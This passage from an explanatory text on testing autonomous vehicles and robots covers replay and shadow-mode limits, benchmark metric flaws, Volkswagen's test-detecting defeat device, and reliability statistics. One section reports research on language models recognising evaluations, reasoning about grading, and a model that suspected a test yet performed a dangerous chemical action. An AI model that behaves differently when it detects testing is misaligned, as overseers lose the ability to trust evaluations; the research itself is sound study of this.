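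Replaying recorded drives on the car's own computer is an open-loop hardware-in-the-loop test. It is safe because no car moves, but the recording does not respond to the software's commands, just as the warehouse robot's recorded scans did not respond to braking.

### A one-degree steering error

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the software steers it 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, away from the direction of the lane. The car then moves sideways at

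20 × sin(0.02) ≈ 0.4 m/s,

which adds up to 1.2 m in three seconds. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 2.1 seconds.

In a replay, the software's steering errors don't change the car's path. A human driver kept the recording car in the middle of the lane, so every image shows the lane from the middle, whatever the software outputs. A steady steering error of one degree therefore looks minor in the log, even though it could take the car out of its lane if the software were driving.

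The replay also can't show how the software would respond to its own drift, so it produces the same log for software that would correct the drift and software that would make it worse. Good software might detect the drift after half a second, when the car is 20 cm off centre, and steer back. Poor software might make a bigger mistake because its training data didn't include views of a lane from that position.

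Replay can also penalize good software. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. For example, if the human driver waited behind a parked van and the software plans a safe path around it, replay counts the difference as an error.

### Shadow mode

*Shadow mode* makes a similar comparison on a live car. A person drives while the software receives the same sensor data and calculates its own commands, which the car logs without executing.

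Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new Autopilot would first run in shadow mode. According to *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), the company wanted statistics on false positives and false negatives to convince customers and regulators that the system was safe. A false positive might be a command to brake for the shadow of a bridge, and a false negative might be no braking command when the driver brakes for a pedestrian. Every car from Tesla's Fremont factory now had the eight cameras and the computer for the new system, as Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* reported, so customers would collect the data by driving.

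Tesla later reported on its testing up to December 2017 in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars had tested the technology in shadow mode, and that it could draw on billions of miles of driving data. It added that these cars were not autonomous vehicles under California law. That description is fair as long as the software's commands cannot reach the steering or the brakes.

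Shadow mode provides much more variety than an archive, but the steering error still stays hidden because a person is keeping the car in its lane. Late reactions are also hard to judge. Suppose the software would brake one second after the driver does. Once the driver brakes, the gap to the car ahead stops shrinking and the software no longer has a reason to brake. The log then contains no braking command, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the software would have stopped in time.

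When the software and the human driver disagree, the mistake may be the driver's. People brake late, drift and change lanes for no good reason, so someone has to decide which of the two was right.

### Planners that did not need the cameras

Academic researchers mostly had no fleet, so they used public recordings. A popular collection is nuScenes, about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore by cars with cameras and lidar. In the usual test, the software plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and the researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. The average distance between the planned and driven positions is the *L2 error*. The researchers also count how often the planned path would have hit something.

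In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Baidu tested a planner that received no camera images or lidar scans. The planner was a small neural network that took in 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average L2 error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison.

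The command contained some information about the recorded path, because researchers commonly derived it from where the human driver went in the next three seconds. Even without the command, the network's error was only 0.35 m. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their own planner an impractical toy that could not drive a real car.

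Li and colleagues also removed the past positions, since a human driver had produced them, and still got an error of 0.35 m. They then tried a rule that needs no training: continue straight ahead at the current speed. Its error was 0.83 m, whereas UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, had an error of 1.03 m when it received no data on the car's own motion. The recordings mostly explain these results. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and a car that is driving straight will usually still be doing so three seconds later.

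The camera-based planners seem to have learned the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything on the road, but its planned paths barely got worse. The paths became absurd when they set the input for the car's speed to 100 m/s.

The L2 score penalizes the one-degree steering error only lightly. The planned path is 0.2 m off after half a second and 1.2 m off after three seconds. With the usual averaging, this otherwise perfect plan scores about 0.5 m. The version of UniAD that its developers released scored 0.66 m. The comparison is rough because city traffic is mostly slower than 20 m/s, but a plan that leaves its lane can still get a respectable score.

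The collision rate was also inaccurate. Zhai and colleagues found that the standard calculation, which divides the road into 0.5 m squares, reported collisions for about 2% of the paths that the human drivers had taken, although none of those drivers had hit anything.

Li and colleagues refined replay testing rather than rejecting it. They used a finer grid and added a measure of the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. On this measure, the straight-ahead rule failed in 8.62% of cases, their motion-only network in 2.93%, and UniAD with motion data in 1.59%, so visual input from the road did help. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) likewise defends open-loop tests as quick and useful, and attributes their problems to the choice of data and metrics.

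### Scoring where a plan would lead

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, tries to repair the metric. It simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds among the recorded traffic, and scores what happens:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable road. TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A plan with full marks except 0.8 for progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. If the plan makes the car drive into another one, NC and the total score are both zero, however close the plan was to the human driver's.

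Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether open-loop scores predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The old L2 error did not predict them well. Among seven planners, UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score, and the planner with the best driving score ranked in the middle on L2 error. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The seven pairs of values in its table give about −0.14, but with so few planners, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

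NAVSIM's rank correlation was far higher, at 0.90 across eight planners. Its progress term alone reached 0.83, but its collision term alone reached only 0.45, probably because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

The planner SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the scoring rules used for these results count slow driving separately from the driving score. A comparison of eight planners, with scores taken from published papers, is weak evidence for a general rule. NAVSIM also shares the basic weakness of replay. The recorded cars keep to their paths whatever the tested car does, and the software plans only once, so it never has to respond to the results of its plan.

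### Rebuilding a drive as a simulation

Developers can also turn the recording into a simulation that the car can move around in. In *Gaussian splatting*, a computer represents the street as a great many soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then draw the street from places the recording car never went. After one second of the steering error, the software would receive a view from 0.4 m to the side, and the engineer could see whether it steers back. They can edit the scene too, for example by removing a parked car or adding a pedestrian.

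The pictures tend to get worse further from the recorded path, because the cameras did not record what was hidden from that path. The other road users also need new behaviour. If they repeat their recorded movements, a car that was following closely will drive through the tested car when the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did. If a program controls them, the test depends on how well that program imitates people.

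HUGSIM, a benchmark built on this technique, lets the tested car leave the recorded path. But *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HUGSIM inherited its scoring from NAVSIM and still rates the path the software planned, not the one the car drove.

*DriveE2E* (2025) also rebuilds real traffic as a closed-loop simulation, and compares five planners on the same scenes in open and closed loop. VAD had the lowest open-loop L2 error, 0.89 m, but UniAD drove best in closed loop, completing 47% of its runs successfully. Baidu's planner, which receives no information about its surroundings, came last in both tests. So with more varied driving than in nuScenes, the open-loop test at least identified the worst planner.

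### When the closed loop helps with the steering

In Bench2Drive, the tested car drives 220 short routes, each with a difficult situation. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Other vehicles in the CARLA simulator react to the tested car, and the car's mistakes accumulate, so the benchmark avoids the main fault of replaying recorded drives.

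Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, most of them at BMW, found that it had faults of a different kind. Most of the tested planners output a series of points to drive through, and a standard controller in the benchmark converts these into steering. The controller also calculates the angle towards the next target point on the route. If that angle is smaller than the planner's, or if the car is far off its planned path, the controller steers towards the target point instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of frames. This helps planners that drift, but may reduce a planner's swerve around an obstacle.

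The target points were also in the wrong place. During training they were typically about 5 m ahead of the car, but in the benchmark they were roughly ten times as far away and jumped by tens of metres. The team corrected both faults and repeated the test with two planners on ten routes. It also tested a dummy that ignores all sensors and drives towards the target points at a constant 5 m/s.

| Planner | Standard benchmark | Planner's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
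|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | not applicable | not applicable |

UniAD and VAD scored about equally well under the standard rules, though the benchmark's controller had done much of UniAD's driving. The dummy scored within five points of both, similar to how the motion-only network had matched the camera-based planners on nuScenes. Ten routes are a small sample, but a drop from 53 to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

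Bench2Drive scores comfort by dividing a drive into one-second segments and counting those without harsh movements, so a stuck car adds to its score every second. Across eight planners, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. The code was also written for ten measurements a second, but CARLA logs twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for moving cars. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues now score comfort per metre driven, which lowers the correlation to 0.06.

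*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends testing planners both on real logs and in a reactive closed loop. Using both is sensible because replayed logs contain real images and a simulator responds to the planner's actions, although neither test puts the planner in control of a real car.

### A real car among simulated vehicles

Times Leader's *How GM is simulating its way to autonomous driving* reports that General Motors seats volunteers in a real Cadillac inside a 360-degree simulator. GM plans to sell a system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and it mainly wants to know how people respond when the car signals them to take over. It has the volunteers play Candy Crush, then measures how many seconds they need to respond. Neither replay nor shadow mode could test this handover.

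Engineers can test the driving software by putting the car on rollers. *Design of Virtual Simulation Test System for Autonomous Vehicle in the Loop* describes a brake-test stand with a rotating plate under the front wheels, which lets them steer by up to 10 degrees. The car stays in place, so the test is well contained. But at 10 degrees, a car with 2.8 m between its axles follows a curve with a radius of about 16 m. Many turns at junctions are tighter, so the stand cannot reproduce them.

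On a closed track the car can make any turn. A receiver measures the car's position and sends it to a traffic simulator, which moves simulated vehicles in response and sends back their positions. The car then brakes or swerves to avoid the simulated vehicles. In *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019), an Audi A3 did this at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It received the simulated vehicles' data by radio, as it might from real vehicles that broadcast their positions.

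A car that relies on cameras can respond to simulated traffic only if the traffic appears in its camera images. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also at Mcity, a computer drew simulated vehicles into the images from the car's front camera. The car ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and was alone on the track. In one run it collided with a simulated vehicle. The car had the right of way, but the researchers judged that a more proactive manoeuvre would have avoided the crash. The car hit nothing physical, but the same collision on a public road might have hurt someone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) presents the same method and lists lower cost and lower risk as its advantages.

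Including a real car in the test can reveal problems that simulation tends to miss. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform built at Tongji University in Shanghai, on which three real and three simulated cars crossed a junction under a cooperative control method. One real car braked more gently than it had in pure simulation, which made another car stop abruptly in the middle of the junction. All six crossed safely, but the method, which had worked smoothly in simulation, evidently needed more work.

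As with the *SimPRIVE* robot, containment is weaker than on a bench, and a car weighs well over a tonne. If it swerves to avoid a simulated truck, it can hit a real lamp post. A safety driver who can't see the truck gets no warning of the swerve. The data link can also fail or lag. At 10 m/s, a delay of 200 ms, the upper limit that Cui and colleagues give for their roadside equipment, puts a vehicle 2 m from where it should be. If a computer adds a truck to the camera image but not to the lidar data, the software receives contradictory evidence that no real truck would produce.

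### How close the track comes to the road

Cui and colleagues compared their platform with real drives in five situations, including roundabouts and unprotected left turns. They found correlations of 0.985 to 0.993 between movements on the platform and those in the real drives, and concluded that the platform was credible. They also saw stronger oscillations on the platform, which they attributed to delays and to simplified models of the other vehicles.

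The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the team first aligned the movements with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and compresses time until two curves match as well as possible. This makes sense when runs start at slightly different moments, but it also removes much of the effect of a delay, one of the main faults the platform could have.

The same platform can continue a test in simulation after a safety driver takes over. A takeover, like shadow mode, leaves open what the software would have done, so the platform copies the scene at that moment into a simulation and lets the software drive on there. In one example, a car was turning left at a T-junction, and the safety driver slowed down to let an oncoming vehicle pass. In the simulation, the software turned first and the oncoming vehicle gave way. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the takeover was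 unnecessary. That is true only if the real oncoming driver would also have given way, and the safety driver was probably right not to risk it.

In *Real-world Troublemaker*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), also at Tongji, use real car-sized targets as traffic and steer them over a dedicated 5G network. A conventional target drives at a fixed speed, so the tested car brakes once and the conflict is over. Their target keeps adjusting its speed to the car's reactions. For an unprotected left turn, they specified how many seconds should separate the two vehicles at the point where their paths cross. The conventional target missed the specified gap by 2.1 seconds on average, and their target missed it by 0.73 seconds. The tested car's sensors detect a physical object, so their data needs no editing, but the car can also hit that object. At 10 m/s, an error of 0.73 seconds is more than 7 m,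 so a planned near miss can become a collision. The targets at Cui's platform have foam bodies for this reason.

In 2026 Tongji began operating a larger system at the same test base. City News Service's *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System* reports that it controls dozens of traffic participants and tests cars in six situations, such as a pedestrian or an animal appearing in fog. The university's description doesn't specify how many of the participants are physical. Some probably are, because Xiong Lu, the dean who presented the system, also worked on *Real-world Troublemaker*. The headline's "world's first" claim calls for some caution, because Gasgoo's *Tongji University launches world's first unmanned cloud-controlled autonomous vehicle testing system* used nearly the same words for a Tongji launch in 2024.

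The carmaker Changan also claims a world first, for a site in Chongqing that combines simulation with a driverless test track. According to IT之家's *效率提升300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (2026), which relays the company's announcement, the system has made testing 300% more efficient and raised the coverage of extreme conditions to 80%. The company doesn't explain there what the 80% is a share of. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Traffic Safety Test System Gets Smart*, report that a team at Chang'an University in Xi'an, which is unrelated to the carmaker, says it can test dangerous situations in three days instead of half a year.

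These figures measure how quickly a facility gets through its tests, not how realistically its simulated drivers behave. *A Cloud-Vehicle Integrated Closed-Loop Testing Framework for Intelligent Chassis* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful figure. In an emergency-braking test that linked a real car to a simulated one, the two cars' speeds matched with 89% accuracy. If that means the simulated car can be 11% too slow, its braking distance can be about 21% too short, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the real car needs 25 m to stop and the simulated one about 20 m. The paper presents the method as preparation for physical tests, which seems the right use for it.

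## Controllers that behave differently when tested: Volkswagen in 2015 and AI models since

A test can give a wrong prediction because its simulation is inaccurate, for example if the simulated car brakes harder than the real one. Tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators even though the car, engine and engine controller were all real, because the controller's software ran the engine differently during the test.

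On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a *defeat device*, software that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving. According to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service, Volkswagen admitted to installing it in nearly half a million diesel vehicles. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

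### How the software recognised the test

In an emissions test, a driver follows a fixed speed profile while the car's driven wheels turn on rollers. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. Regulators publish the profile so that any laboratory can repeat it, but this also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017). They worked from copies of the controller's firmware and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the controller and apparently wrote all its code, while Volkswagen set the adjustable values. The documents call the check that detects testing an "acoustic condition".

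When the engine started, the software checked the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure. The permitted ranges were wide, so most ordinary drives passed too. The software then treated the drive as a test until something ruled that out. Its main evidence was the distance d that the car had covered by time t, which it compared with pairs of curves:

d_lower(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_upper(t)

Each pair formed a band around one or more known tests. Suppose a band allows 5 to 7 km after ten minutes. A car averaging 34 km/h, as in the American city test, has covered 5.7 km and is still inside the band, while a car on a motorway at 100 km/h has covered almost 17 km and is outside it. Once a car had left every band, the software switched to its normal driving mode.

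Some bands were loose, and one matched ten different test cycles. Four firmware versions from December 2014 added a steering wheel check for the loosest bands. The software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, since a car on rollers doesn't need to turn. Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen by then.

The check only had to avoid classifying a test as ordinary driving, which could have made the car fail the test. If the software classified a commute as a test, the car just ran cleanly for a while.

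The result of the check changed how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, instead of the required 120,000. They found the test check in 406 of the 924 firmware versions they analysed, and at least 333 of these had a working band.

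### How road measurements exposed it

Repeating the standard test would never have revealed the problem. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015), the case began with road measurements that West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published in 2014. The measurements showed high emissions but not their cause. Regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen eventually admitted that the cars had a separate calibration for tests.

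Other manufacturers used cruder signals. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, to prevent stalling. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so they missed the extra carbon monoxide. The company paid an $11 million fine.

Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X. The car cleans its nitrogen-oxide trap less often once the engine has run for 1,600 seconds, and the European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test. This may have been literally true, because a timer doesn't detect a test, but the timer had much the same effect as detecting one.

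### How a regularity becomes an input

Ordinary rigs can also change a controller's behaviour by accident, as when a missing brake valve puts it into fallback mode. This works in the same way, because any consistent difference between the rig and the road can affect the controller's output, such as a motionless steering wheel, a sensor without noise or a scene that repeats exactly. Shadow mode also differs consistently from normal operation, because the sensor readings never respond to the controller's commands.

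A learned policy, a controller trained from data, can come to behave differently under test without anyone writing the check. Suppose the warehouse robot learns partly in a simulator with perfect brakes and partly on a dusty floor. It can brake late in the simulator but has to brake early on the floor. If the simulated scanner is free of noise and the real one isn't, training can link clean readings to late braking. The robot would then brake late on any rig that sends clean readings, and its engineers might not know why.

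Something similar has happened in robotics. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) examines policies that learned from simulated and real examples to push an object across a flat surface. A simple classifier could distinguish simulated from real inputs using a policy's internal activity, right up to the last layer before the action. This information helped because the two environments had different physics and required different actions. In one experiment, removing the visual differences lowered the success rate. This is a useful adaptation, not an attempt to pass a test, but it means a simulator result may describe behaviour that the policy shows only in simulation.

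### What researchers have measured in language models

Language models can often recognise a test from its text. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

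The researchers report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and stronger models have come out since.

These figures measure how well a model can tell a test from real use when asked. They don't show that it would raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. The scores also depended on which model had written the real-use records used for comparison. This accounted for about 11% of the variation, so part of what looks like recognising a test may be recognising a writing style.

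*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six models instead of asking them whether a prompt is a test. In all six, a simple classifier of that activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. As with the pushing policies, this shows that the information is present in the model but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Training can make models mention tests more often without anyone intending it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Their post, which OpenAI also published, describes training meant to make OpenAI's o3 and later models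 more capable. Over some of this training, the models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised, even in games.

A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may just have mentioned them less often.

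### Language models in control of simulated machines

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides the closest evidence about robots. It tested six AI models that process both text and images on eleven tasks in which following a seemingly harmless instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as putting away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. In some runs the models only answered questions or wrote a plan, and in others they controlled a simulated robot arm step by step.

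In the hazardous runs where Alt could read the model's reasoning, that reasoning suggested the model suspected a test in 19% of runs with a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs with signs of suspicion ended in a dangerous action, compared with 39% of the others. The model may have acted more safely because it suspected a test, but an obvious hazard could also have caused both the suspicion and the refusal. Alt found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the same model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where it might be expected to refuse, but then mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid.

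Suspicion of being tested also explains little of Alt's main result, that DeepSeek acted dangerously in 2% of chat runs and 80% of runs with the simulated arm. Even if DeepSeek had suspected a test in every chat run and no arm run, a 15-point effect of suspicion would account for less than a fifth of the 78-point difference.

People have deliberately built test recognition into a real engine controller, and researchers have measured it in language models, including some that controlled a simulated arm. None of these studies shows a physical robot with a learned policy behaving better because it recognised a test. The pushing policies, which had no test to pass, come closest.

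### More realistic signals

The obvious remedy is to remove the differences between tests and real operation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes AI agents that ran a simulated habitat with a crew. Early on, the agents noticed that the equipment readings were zero, that the clock had started with the simulation and that names looked like placeholders. The developers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before each test and corrected the other faults. After these changes, three of 672 runs produced reports containing "simulation" or a related word, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. According to the paper, the changes still can't guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real.

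Alt had a similar problem when models met the hazard immediately, and added one or two routine tasks before it. Each correction takes work and removes only a clue that somebody has noticed. Realistic images don't fix unrealistic physics, and simulated images have flaws of their own. A test that varies like ordinary use is also harder to repeat exactly, and repeatability was the reason for having a standard speed profile.

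### Changing the test slightly

Testers can instead keep the standard test and add close variants. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a formal rule called *robust cleanness*, which requires small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output. In a simplified form for a car, with v as the standard speed profile, v′ as a variant, and E and E′ as the emissions from each:

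if |v′(t) − v(t)| ≤ κ_in at every moment, then |E′ − E| ≤ κ_out

Suppose the limits are 15 km/h for speed and 0.1 g/km for nitrogen oxides. A car breaks the rule if it emits 0.08 g/km on the standard profile and 0.40 g/km on a variant within 15 km/h of it. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) reports tests of this kind on a real car. Its emissions rose when testers slightly reordered the city part of the European cycle, and also when they drove the standard cycle a second time. Physics was very unlikely to explain either increase.

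Twenty variants of the American city test would take more than ten hours of driving, plus time for the engine to cool down. Someone also has to set the two limits, and a defeat device with wide enough bands could keep emissions low on every permitted variant.

Regulators can keep the test variants secret. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported that, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers it was adding tests to look for defeat devices. By November, EPA said that tests introduced in September had found a defeat device in Volkswagen's six-cylinder diesels as well. Secrecy makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for the tests, but it also makes it harder for an outside laboratory to check the results.

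### Removing one clue, or looking inside

On a hardware-in-the-loop rig, engineers can change a single clue and repeat the run. For the warehouse robot, they could replace the perfect scanner readings with noise recorded from a real scanner. If the robot then stops well outside the range of its golden runs, the clean readings were affecting its behaviour. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a defeat device, because noise also makes braking harder.

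Researchers can try something similar inside a language model by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. This is better evidence than a classifier can give that models use information about whether they are being tested, but it requires access to the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need this access because models increasingly tell tests from real use. To grant it, developers would have to trust outsiders with some of their most valuable property.

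Conventional software is easier to inspect than a neural network, which contains no curves like Volkswagen's. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that checked each firmware version for those curves in less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. The program detects only pairs of curves, so it would miss Fiat's timer.

### Comparing with the field

Field measurements exposed Volkswagen, and they don't require engineers to guess which clue the controller uses to recognize a test. They are harder to interpret, though, because weather, traffic and driving style change the results. Testing a robot in the field also means losing the rig's containment, and engineers can't responsibly leave a knife in a real toy box to see what the robot does. They can log ordinary work and compare it with rig runs that recreate the same situations, but rare hazards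 may take years to appear in the logs. The comparison also comes after release. The Volkswagen cars in EPA's notice went back to model year 2009, about five years before the university published its road measurements.

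## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller behaves on the rig exactly as it would in a real aisle. If it runs for 1,000 hours without hitting a pallet, it might still fail once every 2,000 hours on average and have passed the test by luck. A clean record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and for dangerous machines that limit is usually too high to be reassuring.

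### The 3/T bound

Let λ be the average number of failures per hour, and assume that it stays constant. The probability of getting through T hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT).

When λT = 3, this comes to just under 5%. A controller with a failure rate of 3/T or more would therefore produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so after T clean hours an engineer can say with 95% confidence that

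λ < 3/T.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 333 hours. A hundred robots that each work 5,000 hours a year run for 500,000 hours in total, so the clean record is compatible with up to 1,500 collisions a year. The real number may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing is too short to establish that.

To show that a controller fails less than once in ten million hours, engineers need 30 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 3,400 years on one bench, because a rig with real hardware cannot run faster than real time. A hundred benches would still need 34 years. With software-in-the-loop tests, 10,000 computers each running a simulation at ten times real speed would finish in under two weeks, but they would not test the real processor or its timing.

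One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Engineers would normally fix the fault, but that changes the software, so the earlier hours become weaker evidence.

The same rule applies to separate runs. After 300 clean runs of the pallet test, it puts the chance of failure per run below 1%. But the runs have to vary as real encounters do, because repeating one run 300 times gives little evidence about how the controller would handle a different one.

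If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a controller that has run for T hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another T hours without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore says that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

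*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. The two NASA engineers considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that limit, it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testers with one unit would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units they would expect to wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten units.

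Butler and Finelli then considered speeding up the tests, which helps with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing takes only about 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and designers tend to use most of the computer's capacity, which leaves little room to run the tests faster.

Developers can also fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs from a program, and the share of inputs on which it failed fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

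A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If the versions fail independently, testers can measure each one's failure rate and multiply. Three versions that each fail once in a million executions would then have two fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers seem to find the same things difficult. Proving that a particular set of versions fails independently enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

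This leaves a choice between accepting a less demanding target and giving up on measuring whether the software meets the original one. Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't rule out software this reliable, and testing is still as useful as ever for finding bugs. Their argument also depends on how strict the target is. If a warehouse could tolerate one dented pallet per 10,000 robot-hours, ten benches could produce the necessary 30,000 clean hours in about four months.

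### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, made the same calculation in miles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe takes

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

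Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Demonstrating a small improvement on human drivers can take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

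Crashes of all kinds are more common than fatal ones, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. On a mailing list about system safety, Peter Bishop read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough. A hundred cars would drive that far in a year. Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

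### Test conditions and real conditions

The calculations by Butler and Finelli and by RAND both depend on that condition. The overall chance of failure per trip, F, is a sum over the situations that a machine can meet:

F = Σ pₛ · fₛ

Here pₛ is how often situation s occurs and fₛ is how often the machine fails in it. Suppose one trip in 100 involves a pallet in shiny wrapping, and the robot hits 10% of these pallets but no others, so in service it fails on one trip in 1,000. If the rig never simulates shiny wrapping, 30,000 clean runs would suggest a failure rate below one in 10,000, and more runs would make this wrong estimate look more certain.

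The software that failed on Ariane 5 had a clean record from its flights on Ariane 4, and Volkswagen's diesel cars had one from laboratory emissions tests. Likewise, a fleet that drives mostly on motorways can build up an impressive mileage that provides little evidence of how it will perform on city streets.

### Making rare events frequent

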